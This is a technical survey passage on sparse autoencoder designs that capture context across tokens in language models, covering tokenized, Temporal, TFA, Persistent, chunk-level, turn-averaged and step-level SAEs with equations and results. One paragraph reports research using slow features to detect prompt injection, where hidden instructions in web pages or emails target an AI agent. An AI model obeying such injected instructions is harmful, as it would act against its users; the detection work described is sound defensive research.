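Dooms and Wilhelm do this by adding one learned vector for each vocabulary item. If $w_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $\ell_{w_i}$ is its vector in the table, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x}_i = b + \ell_{w_i} + \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x_i)\, d_k$$

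The encoder is unchanged and reads only $x_i$, so computing the features doesn't require the table. Reconstructing the activation, however, requires knowing which token it came from.

In "the river bank", the activation at "bank" might have a component of 1 along the direction for the word itself and 2 along the water direction. An ordinary SAE needs two features to reconstruct it. With a lookup table, the entry for "bank" can supply the word component every time the word occurs, so the SAE needs only the water feature.

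Each table entry starts as half the activation its token produces alone, and training then adjusts it. Dooms and Wilhelm raised the table's learning rate to as much as 100 times that of the rest of the SAE, because training updates an entry only when its token appears.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction error of ordinary SAEs with about 25 percent fewer active features. That count leaves out the one vector the lookup table adds for each token, but one vector is only about 3 percent of a 30-feature budget, so it doesn't explain the gain. Across the GPT-2 layers tested, tokenized TopK SAEs reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster, though training on the same amount of data took 3 to 5 percent longer.

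The table's main drawback is its memory use. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so the table holds about 39 million numbers, twice as many as an SAE with 12,288 features.

The table also helped in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, although the researchers trained those SAEs on only 70 million tokens. The middle columns show how much the model's loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the activation:

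| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | TopK | TopK with lookup table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

The table's benefit shrinks with depth, as expected if later activations depend less on the current token. Results from three layers of one undertrained model can't establish this, but they suggest that the table will help least in the late layers of large models.

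### What the features do instead

An SAE can reconstruct activations better without learning more features about context. Dooms and Wilhelm repeated the single-token test on their tokenized SAEs and found that fewer than 5 percent of features responded strongly to any token on its own. They also took the text that activated each feature most and cut it to its last one, two, three or more tokens, to find how many the feature needed to activate. More features needed at least three tokens in the tokenized SAE than in a standard one.

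In a small blind study, the researchers scored 20 features from each of several SAEs for complexity, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep meaning. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 when they added the table to a TopK SAE, but they warn that the sample is too small to prove much.

In Dooms and Wilhelm's list of the tokenized SAE's first features, one responds to movie storylines and another activates only when the current token has already appeared in the prompt, but most of the others respond to parts of words, two-token phrases or words near punctuation. The table has removed the need for single-token features, and features for short phrases have largely replaced them. This fits the frequency argument, since common phrases also occur far more often than any long-range pattern. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to phrases, which would require an efficient way to store a very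 large number of them.

### The "Golden Gate Bridge" problem

An earlier version of the method also removed the token's direction from the encoder's input, so the encoder read only what the features had to reconstruct. This made features for names harder to recognize. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, normally fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", given suitable earlier text, but without the token directions such features tended not to fire on those words.

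This problem is less severe in the published version because its encoder receives the whole activation. But a feature doesn't reduce reconstruction error by reproducing what the table already supplies, so training could weaken the feature's response to the words for its concept. Someone who sees no bridge feature active on "Bridge" should check that token's table entry before concluding that the model isn't representing the bridge.

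Ambiguous words could cause a subtler version of the problem. If most uses of "bank" in the training data are financial, the table entry for "bank" will probably include some of the money direction. The SAE then has little of that direction left to reconstruct in "the savings bank", so its money feature may stay off. In "the river bank", the SAE has to add a water direction and cancel the money direction that came from the table. Its features would describe how a use of the word differs from the usual one, and the common meaning would look like no context. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

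### The Temporal SAE

The lookup table makes token features unnecessary but does not reward features for following context. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) add such a reward to the training loss. They start from the idea that the meaning of a text changes slowly from token to token, while grammar and word choice change quickly. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should fire only on words like "plants".

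They divide the SAE's features into two groups. The first 20 percent are "high-level" and the other 80 percent are "low-level". With $h$ high-level features out of $m$, the loss has two reconstruction terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_H = \Big\lVert x_t - b - \sum_{k=1}^{h} f_k(x_t)\, d_k \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_L = \Big\lVert x_t - b - \sum_{k=1}^{m} f_k(x_t)\, d_k \Big\rVert^2$$

The first loss term trains the high-level features to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own. The second uses all features, so the low-level ones learn to reconstruct what the high-level ones miss. So far this is a Matryoshka SAE with two levels.

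The new part is a contrastive loss, which applies only to the high-level features. Training loads activations in pairs from neighboring tokens and shuffles the pairs, so that a batch mixes many texts. Write $z_t^{(i)}$ for the high-level features of the later token in pair $i$, $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ for those of the earlier token, and $s$ for cosine similarity. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}} \;+\; \text{the same with the two tokens' roles swapped}$$

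The fraction is large when a token's features resemble those of its own neighbor more than those of tokens from other pairs, called negatives. Without negatives, an SAE could minimize the loss by making every high-level feature constant, because constant features are identical across tokens.

With a batch of two pairs, suppose the similarity is 0.8 between neighbors and 0.1 between tokens from different texts. Each logarithm in the first sum then contributes $-\log\big(e^{0.8}/(e^{0.8}+e^{0.1})\big)$, or 0.40. If all features were constant, every similarity would be 1 and each logarithm would contribute $-\log(1/2)$, or 0.69. A loss that only penalized differences between neighbors would be zero, its minimum, for constant features.

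In the earlier example of a ten-token contract passage, one "contract" feature and ten narrow features gave the same reconstruction error and L0. The contrastive loss favors the single feature because that feature gives neighboring tokens similar activations. The loss is used only in training, so the finished SAE still encodes one token at a time.

The loss distinguishes fairly weakly between good and bad sparse features, because their activations can't be negative and so the similarity can't fall below 0. With 1,000 pairs, each logarithm in the loss contributes 6.91 when the features are constant and 5.91 when they separate the texts perfectly. Bhalla and colleagues suggest trying a form of the loss better suited to sparse features. The negatives can also come from texts on the same subject. The loss pushes those apart too, so it rewards features that identify a particular document as well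 as features that identify its subject.

### Reconstruction and smoothness

Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each had about 16,000 features and a target of 20 active features per token, as did the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs they were compared with.

Their smoothness score takes each feature's largest change between neighboring tokens, relative to the change in the activation itself, and averages it over features and texts. Lower is smoother. For the Temporal SAE, the table gives the score of the high-level features only:

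| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Features that ever fire | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Temporal | 94% | 87% | 0.09 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 95% | 89% | 0.12 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 95% | 84% | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal | 75% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 75% | 76% | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 76% | 66% | 0.13 |

The contrastive loss lowers explained variance by at most one percentage point. Scores for automatically generated explanations were equal on Gemma and slightly lower on Pythia (0.81 compared with 0.83 and 0.85), a difference well within the spread of the scores.

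The smoothness gain is small when all features are counted together. On Gemma, they scored 0.12, close to BatchTopK's 0.13, while the low-level features alone scored 0.15. The rapid changes have mostly moved into the low-level group, as designed. The contrastive loss also trains for something close to smoothness, so a better score is weak evidence that the features capture meaning.

### Probes for subject, source and grammar

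The probes are a more independent test. Bhalla and colleagues took questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and ran the last 20 tokens of each through the SAEs. They trained classifiers to predict three labels for each token from its features:

- the subject of the question, such as European history or professional medicine, as a measure of semantics
- which question the token came from, as a measure of context
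- the token's part of speech, as a measure of syntax

Some classifiers were limited to 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, and others could use all of them. On both models, the Temporal SAE beat the two ordinary designs on semantics and context and lost little or nothing on syntax. The same pattern appeared on Wikipedia and a large collection of web text.

The context label is the weakest evidence of the three, because the contrastive loss trains features to be similar within a text and different between texts, which is almost the same task as predicting that label. The subject label is better evidence, because the loss never rewards similar features for two separate biology questions and may even push those features apart.

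For Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time and measured the effect on probes with five features. The table gives changes in percentage points compared with the standard Temporal SAE:

| Change | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token instead of the previous one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Make 50% of features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
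| Make 10% of features high-level | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Replace the contrastive loss with a penalty on differences between neighbors | −7 | −10 | +1 |

Without the negatives (last row), the SAE lost 7 points on semantics and 10 on context. But the high-level features did not collapse into constants. The share of features that ever fired rose by 6 percentage points, and the features became less smooth, which is odd for a penalty on change. The first reconstruction term probably prevents collapse by itself, since constant features can't reconstruct activations that vary. The negatives seem to matter more for making texts distinguishable than for preventing collapse.

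The first two rows show a trade-off. Using a random token from up to about 25 positions back rewards longer persistence, which improves results on identifying the text but worsens them on part of speech. Results on semantics barely change, so an SAE can get better at recognizing a particular text without representing its subject much better. Differences of one or two points probably mean little.

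The groups are also not fully separated. Bhalla and colleagues found part-of-speech information in both. The loss makes this likely, because it trains the high-level features to reconstruct whole activations by themselves, including the part that comes from the current word.

They also joined unrelated texts, among them a letter by Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*, and plotted the most active features. Most features switched at the boundaries, but a few from an earlier text kept firing in a later one. The researchers suggest the model itself carries over some information from the earlier text. A feature that stays on for a long time can therefore accurately reflect the activation and still misdescribe the current passage.

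### When context matters at one token

The Temporal SAE is based on the assumption that high-level information is nearly constant across neighboring tokens, which is reasonable for a text's subject, language or style. But much of the information that context supplies is short-lived. The water component in "the river bank" matters at "bank" and may be irrelevant two words later. The induction feature that Kissane and colleagues found, which predicts "board" after a second "black", depends entirely on earlier text and may fire on a single token. In "the witness did not see the car", the "not" reverses the meaning of "see", but a feature for negated verbs need not stay active for "the car".

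The contrastive loss discourages all of these in the high-level group, but they can still appear among the low-level features, which have no smoothness requirement. The group names can mislead readers into treating the high-level group as context and the low-level group as grammar, and so misclassifying an induction feature as grammar. Readers could also mistake features for indentation in code or text in capital letters for features of meaning, since both can persist for many lines.

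Even features for broad concepts may not be smooth. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that conceptual features in per-token SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions across a text. The contrastive loss corrects an SAE error if the sparsity budget causes these gaps, but it smooths over a real pattern if the model represents a concept only at the tokens where it uses it. The probes can't distinguish these cases because every token of a question has the same subject and source labels.

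Later work uses the Temporal SAE as a baseline and raises two further doubts about it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* objects to deciding in advance which features will be slow, because persistence varies widely between features. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed cue words such as "wait" and tested whether SAEs for Qwen3.5-9B could detect backtracking in a model's reasoning. The Temporal SAE detected fewer than 5 percent of the cases.

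## Training an SAE that reads more than one token

The Temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues still encodes each token alone. Several other SAEs read more than one token. Some attend to earlier activations or carry a feature's activation forward, and others encode the average of a whole passage. All of them can represent information that persists across tokens more efficiently than a per-token SAE, but they have different drawbacks.

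### Separating the predictable part

*Priors in Time* follows its criticism of the independence prior with an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA). TFA splits each activation into a predictable part, built from earlier activations, and a novel part that holds whatever they didn't supply:

$$x_t \approx D z_t^{p} + D z_t^{n}$$

Both parts use the same decoder directions, the columns of $D$. To get the predictable code, TFA turns every activation into a long list of feature strengths, $u_t = \phi(D^{\top} x_t)$, where $\phi$ combines a ReLU with a linear map. A single attention layer then mixes the earlier lists. The current token supplies the query, and the earlier tokens supply the keys and values:

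$$z_t^{p} = \text{Attn}\big(u_t;\; u_1, \dots, u_{t-1}\big), \qquad z_t^{n} = \sigma\big(D^{\top}(x_t - D z_t^{p})\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is TopK or BatchTopK, so the novel code is an ordinary sparse code of what is left after subtracting the predictable part. The training loss is

$$\lVert x_t - D(z_t^{p} + z_t^{n}) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t^{n})$$

The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel code. TFA therefore assumes that the novel parts of different tokens are independent, but it lets the full codes be as similar as the text requires. The researchers point out that even this weaker assumption may be wrong.

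Suppose every activation in a passage from a contract has a component of 5 along a "contract" direction, and the current token adds a component of 1 along a "signature" direction. An ordinary SAE needs two active features to represent the current token's activation. TFA can get the contract component from the earlier tokens, so its sparse code only has to represent the signature component.

TFA uses the current activation to compute the first part, so "predictable" doesn't mean that TFA could forecast this part before the token arrived. The query comes from the current activation, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes TFA as also scaling the predicted code to fit that activation as well as possible. The predictable part is therefore what TFA can rebuild from earlier activations when it already has the current one.

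In *Priors in Time*, the researchers trained TFA and ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the activations:

| Method | Stories | Web text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| TopK SAE | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.154 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.149 |
| TFA | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.152 |
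| Predictable part trained alone | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

TFA matches the ordinary SAEs and does a little better on stories. Its predictable part makes up 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction's length, depending on the kind of text.

The predictable part makes up about 80 percent of an activation's length, but length is a poor measure of how much information comes from context. The predictable part of the trained TFA explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance by itself, while the novel part explained 64 to 66 percent. A component that is the same at every token adds length but explains no variance, so much of the predictable part may just be the average activation. The scores on web text also support this. The ReLU SAE had an error of 0.19 and left 31 percent of the variance unexplained. If both scores use the same squared error, always guessing the average activation would give an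 error of 0.19/0.31, or about 0.6. The predictable part's error was 0.49, which is only somewhat better.

TFA differs more clearly from ordinary SAEs when the signal is split into slowly and quickly changing halves. Ordinary SAEs had similarity scores of about 0.35 for the slow half and 0.54 for the quick half. TFA's predictable code scored 0.75 and 0.18, and its novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. TFA has therefore separated slow and quick signals that ordinary SAEs mix, although the predictable code comes from a weighted average of earlier tokens, which will usually change slowly whatever it contains.

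### Stories, garden paths and a hidden map

The researchers then compared the codes on three kinds of text where context matters in different ways.

The researchers first took short children's stories and grouped the tokens in each story by how similar their codes were. Groups based on predictable codes roughly matched events in the plot. Groups based on ordinary SAE codes were scattered through the story and mostly followed word identity, so one "and" was grouped with another. Next, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with clear boundaries between events. The researchers subtracted the average code and compared pairs of tokens from the same event with pairs from different events. Predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while SAE codes and novel codes showed little similarity between tokens in general.

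This result is complicated by the fact that tokens from the same event are usually close together. Their predictable codes are averages over nearly the same earlier tokens, so they would be similar even in a story without events. The similarity maps are better evidence because they show blocks that seem to begin and end at the event boundaries, whereas a plain running average would change gradually.

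The second experiment used garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong first interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun until "the boat" shows that it is the verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 such sentences and 50 controls with an unambiguous subject, such as "The sailors man the boat". The researchers averaged the codes separately over the subject, verb and object of each sentence. They reasoned that readers can't settle the ambiguity before they reach the object, so the similarity between subject and verb should be about the same in both versions. It was about the same for the predictable codes, but it changed a great deal for ordinary SAE codes and novel codes.

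They conclude that TFA parses these sentences correctly, but the test can't establish that. The two versions differ in their subject words, so a code that depended little on individual words would pass without representing any grammar. Also, because of the causal mask, the vector at "man" contains nothing from "the boat", so a code computed from that vector and the words before it can't hold the corrected interpretation.

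In the third experiment, the structure came only from context. The researchers took a small graph, assigned a familiar word such as "apple" or "car" to each node, and generated text by walking randomly from node to node for 500 tokens. After reading enough of this text, Gemma 2 2B predicts words that are neighbors on the graph, and a two-dimensional plot of its activations resembles the graph. The same plot of TFA's predictable codes reproduced the graph clearly, while SAE codes and novel codes reproduced only part of it. The researchers also moved the last token to another node's position in the plot. With predictable codes, the model's next prediction changed to suit the new node for 4 of the 9 nodes, an effect that no other code produced.

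The random walk itself also helps TFA here. The words just before a node are mostly its neighbors, so averaging over recent words puts neighboring nodes close together even if the model has not inferred any graph. The edited predictions are harder to explain this way, though only four of nine attempts succeeded.

TFA also transferred to chat text without further training. On conversations from a chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and moved along a smooth path as a conversation went on. On a measure of how winding the paths were, where lower values mean straighter paths, the predictable codes scored about 2 and the other codes scored 25 to 30.

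### What TFA costs

The two parts of TFA reconstruct the same activation together, so the more one part reconstructs, the less is left for the other. Early in training, the sparse novel code reconstructs most of the activation, because copying an activation is easier than predicting it. In a successful run, the predictable part later reconstructs most of it. In some runs, the novel code suddenly became dominant again, which made the predictable part useless. This was rare on Gemma but frequent on Llama 3.1 8B until the researchers switched the novel code from TopK to BatchTopK.

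At layer 26 of Llama, about four-fifths of the way through the model, the predictable part often did not dominate. The researchers suggest that late layers discard context they no longer need for the next prediction. That may be right, but a failed training run would look the same, because the novel part dominates in both cases.

The competing paper *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* trained its own TFA with 16,384 features and got worse results. This TFA explained 62 percent of the variance on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 73 percent for a BatchTopK SAE. On Pythia-160M, the figures were 91 and 94 percent. The paper used half as many training tokens as the original researchers, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. Automatically generated explanations also fitted the TFA's novel features less well than BatchTopK's features, with scores of 0.78 and 0.74 compared with 0.87 and 0.91.

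The predictable code isn't sparse. With the novel code limited to 20 nonzero entries, the full code had about 3,700 on Gemma and 2,700 on Pythia, which is too many to read. *Priors in Time* therefore analyzes the predictable part through plots and similarities between tokens, and applies the usual feature-by-feature explanations only to the novel part. It also found that the attention patterns have simple structure and that a much narrower attention layer reconstructs activations about equally well, which might make the predictable part easier to interpret.

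### A memory for each feature

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a much smaller change. Each feature first activates as in a BatchTopK SAE. The activation $a_k(t)$ then updates a state $h_k(t)$, and the decoder reads the states instead of the activations:

$$h_k(t) = r_k\, h_k(t-1) + (1 - r_k)\, a_k(t), \qquad \hat{x}_t = b + \sum_k h_k(t)\, d_k$$

The rate $r_k$ is the share of a feature's state that carries over from one token to the next. Each feature has its own learned rate, with a maximum of 0.999, and all states start each sequence at zero.

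Suppose a feature with a rate of 0.9 activates once with a strength of 10. Its state becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the feature then stays off, the state shrinks by a tenth at each token, and ten tokens later it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If the feature instead keeps activating at 10, the state climbs toward 10 and reaches 6.5 after ten tokens. A slow feature therefore responds weakly to a single activation and strongly to a sustained run.

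Training determines each feature's role. It raises a feature's rate if carrying that feature's state forward lowers the reconstruction error, and lowers the rate otherwise. On Pythia-160M, the median rate was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.44. Starting training from very different rates gave almost the same distribution.

| Rate | State after one activation of 10 | One token later | Ten tokens later |
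|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (median) | 8.7 | 1.1 | practically 0 |
| 0.44 (95th percentile) | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

So most features retain very little of their state from earlier tokens. Even at the 95th percentile, a feature loses more than half of its state with each token. The slowest-decaying feature described individually is a Gemma feature for cosmology. Its rate is 0.918, so its state halves about every eight tokens unless it activates again.

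These rates suggest a short memory compared with ordinary SAE features, whose signal stayed raised for hundreds of tokens. Since attention already keeps lasting information in each token's vector, a feature can probably detect it again at each token and needs little memory of its own. The median rate rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B, but the researchers had not tested whether larger models learn higher rates because they use more context.

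The memory has little effect on reconstruction. On Pythia, persistent SAEs explained 93 percent of the variance and BatchTopK SAEs explained 94 percent. On Gemma, both explained 73 percent. This agrees with the earlier finding that past activations could remove less than one percent of an ordinary SAE's error.

These SAEs also use more nonzero values per token than their stated budget suggests. About 22 features activate on each token, but values carried over from earlier tokens bring the number of nonzero states to 476 on Pythia and 560 on Gemma. Most of the carried-over values are tiny. With only the 20 largest states kept on Gemma, the SAE explained 68.9 percent of the variance, compared with 71.7 percent for BatchTopK under the same limit. With 40 states, it explained 71.8 percent. The researchers describe this as reconstructing as well as standard SAEs, which slightly overstates the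 Gemma result, since both standard designs did better when limited to 20.

### Slow features and the subject of a text

The main argument for Persistent SAEs is that their rates sort features by how broad they are. Features with high rates often had labels for broad subjects, such as population studies of cancer, while features with low rates had labels for specific strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." Slow features were active more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast ones at nouns. This makes slow features harder to explain from the tokens where they activate. On Gemma, explanations of the slowest 1 percent scored 0.79, compared with 0.89 for the fastest half.

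To check whether the slow features track a text's subject, the researchers joined equal-length passages from exam questions in five subjects, including astronomy and European history. A linear probe had to identify the current subject at each token. They gave it different shares of the features and scored it by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As a comparison, they took an ordinary BatchTopK SAE for Gemma and averaged its activations over time after training, using the same update rule:

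| Features given to the probe | Variance explained | AUC with 1% | AUC with 10% | AUC with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, random order | 73% | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged afterward at rate 0.9, random order | 33% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged afterward with learned rates, slowest first | 73% | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 73% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
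| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 73% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1 percent, or 164 features, did nearly as well as both the whole dictionary and features chosen using the subject labels. Fitting the rates to an already trained SAE didn't produce this concentration, so the features and their rates have to be learned together. The slowest features give researchers a short list to examine without needing any labels.

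With all features available (the last column), averaging ordinary SAE features at a rate of 0.9 gave 0.91, well above the Persistent SAE's 0.83, although the researchers say that the Persistent SAE beats all of these baselines. The averaged features are useless for reconstruction, but someone who only wants to identify a passage's subject can do better with an ordinary SAE and a running average. In the other columns, the random order puts the ordinary SAE at a disadvantage. Its features could have been ranked by measured persistence, which needs no labels either.

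The same paper applies slow features to prompt injection, in which text from a web page or email contains hidden instructions for an AI agent. The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B records of another model's actions and trained a probe at the end of the injected text to detect the injection, then tested the same probe up to 350 tokens later. The probe's accuracy fell toward chance with ordinary SAE features, while the states of slow features kept a clearer signal. Pushing Gemma's activations along a direction built from the slow features also had a larger effect on its answer about whether an injection had occurred than pushing them along directions from other features.

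Memory alone is unlikely to explain a signal that lasts 350 tokens. At a rate of 0.99, only 3 percent of a state remains after 350 tokens, and at 0.9 almost nothing does. Most of the signal probably comes from slow features activating again later, one of two sources the researchers mention. If so, Gemma itself still carried information about the injection, which the slow features kept detecting.

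### Encoding the average of a passage

Averaging a passage's activations before encoding them is an even simpler way to favor lasting information. In a 100-token passage, a component of 2 on every token is still 2 in the average, while a component of 10 on only one token shrinks to 0.1. Learning features for single words would therefore do little to reduce the SAE's reconstruction error.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, published in September 2026, Wang and colleagues trained what they call chunk-level SAEs. They took two neighboring chunks of text, $A$ and $B$, of between 32 and 512 tokens each, and ran the model on them separately. Each chunk's average activation is

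$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L_A} \sum_{t \in A} x_t$$

The first design, Mean-Chunk, encodes this average and reconstructs it. The second, Cross-Chunk, encodes the average of one chunk and predicts the average of the other. Writing $g(\mu)$ for the SAE's output on an input $\mu$, and leaving out the auxiliary term that revives dead features, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert g(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert g(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert^2 + \lVert g(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert^2\Big)$$

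Cross-Chunk gains nothing from details that appear in only one of the chunks. A third design, Joint-Chunk, uses all of its features to reconstruct its own chunk and half of them to predict the neighboring chunk.

All of the SAEs read layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and had 65,536 features. Per-token SAEs were allowed an average of 128 active features per token, and chunk-level SAEs were allowed the same average per chunk.

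To find out what the features represent, the researchers sampled 1,000 from each SAE and gave a language model ten passages that strongly activated each one. The model was not told which SAE a feature came from. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared an idea or function that no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. In Mean-Chunk, 34.8 percent of features passed, compared with 17.2 percent in BatchTopK. With samples this large, chance can't explain the gap. But the model was given full passages rather than the specific tokens where a feature activated, which favors features trained on whole passages.

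The retrieval test measured how well each method could use one chunk to find another from the same document among 749 candidates. The matching chunks shared few words, so word overlap was little help. Cross-Chunk ranked the right chunk in its top five 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the Temporal SAE, the best per-token design. Random guessing would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. Cross-Chunk had an advantage because it was trained to predict one part of a document from another. The result shows that this training works on new documents, but not that it would help equally with unrelated tasks.

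### Backtracking without "wait"

The largest gap came from the backtracking test, where the Temporal SAE did so badly. Backtracking here means revising an earlier choice after hitting an obstacle. A language model wrote the backtracking passages, and the researchers picked the feature in each SAE that best detected them. They then had the passages rewritten without the cue words. Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66 percent of the rewritten passages, while BatchTopK's and the Temporal SAE's each detected under 5 percent.

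The researchers designed the rewrites to target the weaknesses of the per-token SAEs, leaving out general cue words and the words on which the per-token features had been most active. A matching set of passages kept those words but removed the backtracking. The test is therefore good evidence that the per-token features depended on particular words, but weaker evidence that Mean-Chunk's feature doesn't, because nobody removed the words that contributed most to that feature.

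On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate across the kinds of reasoning tested. The scoring method also had a large effect. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks and reset the detection threshold, it detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages but rejected 24 points more of the passages that had the cue words without backtracking. Some of the difference between the designs therefore comes from when activations are averaged rather than what the features have learned.

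### Turns in a conversation

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* applies the same idea to chat by training an SAE on the average activation over one turn, meaning everything the user or the assistant writes before the other replies. The activations come from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and each turn gets 128 active features regardless of its length.

In one example, the assistant states that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE activates a feature for wrong answers to digit puzzles. The per-token SAE's strongest features cover digits and arithmetic, and none of them covers the mistake. The researchers chose this example by hand, but they also ran larger tests on 2,000 turns:

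- A judge compared lists of feature descriptions with a summary of the turn and chose the more complete list. The turn-averaged SAE won 88 percent of its comparisons.
- A judge used a list of descriptions to pick the right turn out of ten. Per-token features succeeded 95 percent of the time when ranked by their highest activation, and turn-averaged features 74 percent.

Turn-averaged features thus describe a turn more fully, while per-token features preserve the details that distinguish it. The first result depends on the judge's prompt. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's reply, a common way to control the format, the turn-averaged SAE's win rate in their check fell from 83 to 49 percent. Another judge model still preferred the turn-averaged features with the same kind of prompt.

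The turn-averaged SAE loses so much detail that its error on single tokens was 1.80, where 0 is perfect and an output of all zeros would score 1. The researchers' nested SAE avoids most of this problem. Half of its features learn to reconstruct the average of a turn, and all of them together reconstruct each token. Its error on tokens was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for a per-token SAE. Its error on turn averages was 0.116, compared with 0.097 for the turn-averaged SAE.

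Turn averages also make it practical to map influences between features in long conversations. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, a graph over four layers has about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000. The researchers tested this with a system prompt containing 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight separate user questions, each relevant to one paragraph. The relevant paragraph's share of influence rose for every question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. Turn-averaged features also explained less of the model's computation than per-token or nested features.

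### What a reasoning step adds

Averaging keeps what a passage has in common with its surroundings. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, aim for the opposite and try to isolate what one step of a worked solution adds to the steps before it. Their encoder is a small language model that reads the earlier steps $C$ and the current step $s$. Its last vector becomes a sparse code, and a second language model uses the earlier steps and this code to write out the current step:

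$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W \cdot \text{Enc}(C, s) + b\big), \qquad \hat{s} = \text{Dec}(C, z)$$

The decoder already has the earlier steps, so the code doesn't need to store a number that the current step repeats. A penalty on the total strength of the code discourages storing such numbers.

Yang and colleagues trained linear probes on these codes for math problems. On a set of grade-school problems, the probes predicted whether a step was correct with 79 to 81 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for combined per-token features and 70 percent for a simple baseline. On harder problems, the per-token features did slightly better, at 87 percent compared with 83 to 86 percent for the codes. The codes were far better for predicting a step's length and first token, which is unsurprising because the decoder needs that information to rebuild the step.

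The researchers also suggest that language models have some information about whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment doesn't support this, because the encoder has already read the complete step. The SAE also reconstructs text rather than another model's activations, so its features describe how its own small encoder represents the text. The experiment doesn't test whether a larger model that wrote the solution used the same features.

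### How the designs compare

TFA and Persistent SAEs still produce a code for every token, while the averaging designs produce one code for a whole passage and so can't show where in it something happened.

| Design | What one code depends on | Nonzero entries | Added parameters | Location in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFA | the current activation and all earlier ones | 20 novel, about 2,700–3,700 in total | about 1.07 billion | one code per token, but the predictable part mixes many |
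| Persistent SAE | the current activation and each feature's own past | about 22 new, 476–560 in total | 16,384 | exact for activations, blurred for states |
| Chunk-level SAE | the average of 32–512 tokens | about 128 per chunk | none | lost within the chunk |
| Turn-averaged SAE | the average of one turn | about 128 per turn | none | lost within the turn |
| Step-level SAE | the text of a step and the steps before it | limited by total strength, not by number | two small language models | lost within the step |

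The first two rows come from *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, which compared both designs with 16,384 features each. The attention layer in TFA made TFA 15 times as large as an ordinary SAE on Gemma and 43 times as large on Pythia.

The averaging designs lose most of the effect of context that acts on a single word. The water component of 2.0 at "bank" in "the river bank" would contribute only 0.02 to the average over a 100-token passage. If the rest of the passage is about something else, no feature is likely to represent the water component. An induction feature that activates on one token would be lost in the same way.

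### Prediction without movement

None of these designs shows how the model used context, because earlier text can predict an activation even when the model has moved no information from that text. In the chunk-level experiments, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the two chunks separately, so attention could not carry information between them. A small neural network still predicted 68 percent of the variance in one chunk's average activation from the other chunk's average. Two passages about volcanoes, for example, produce similar activations because they share a topic.

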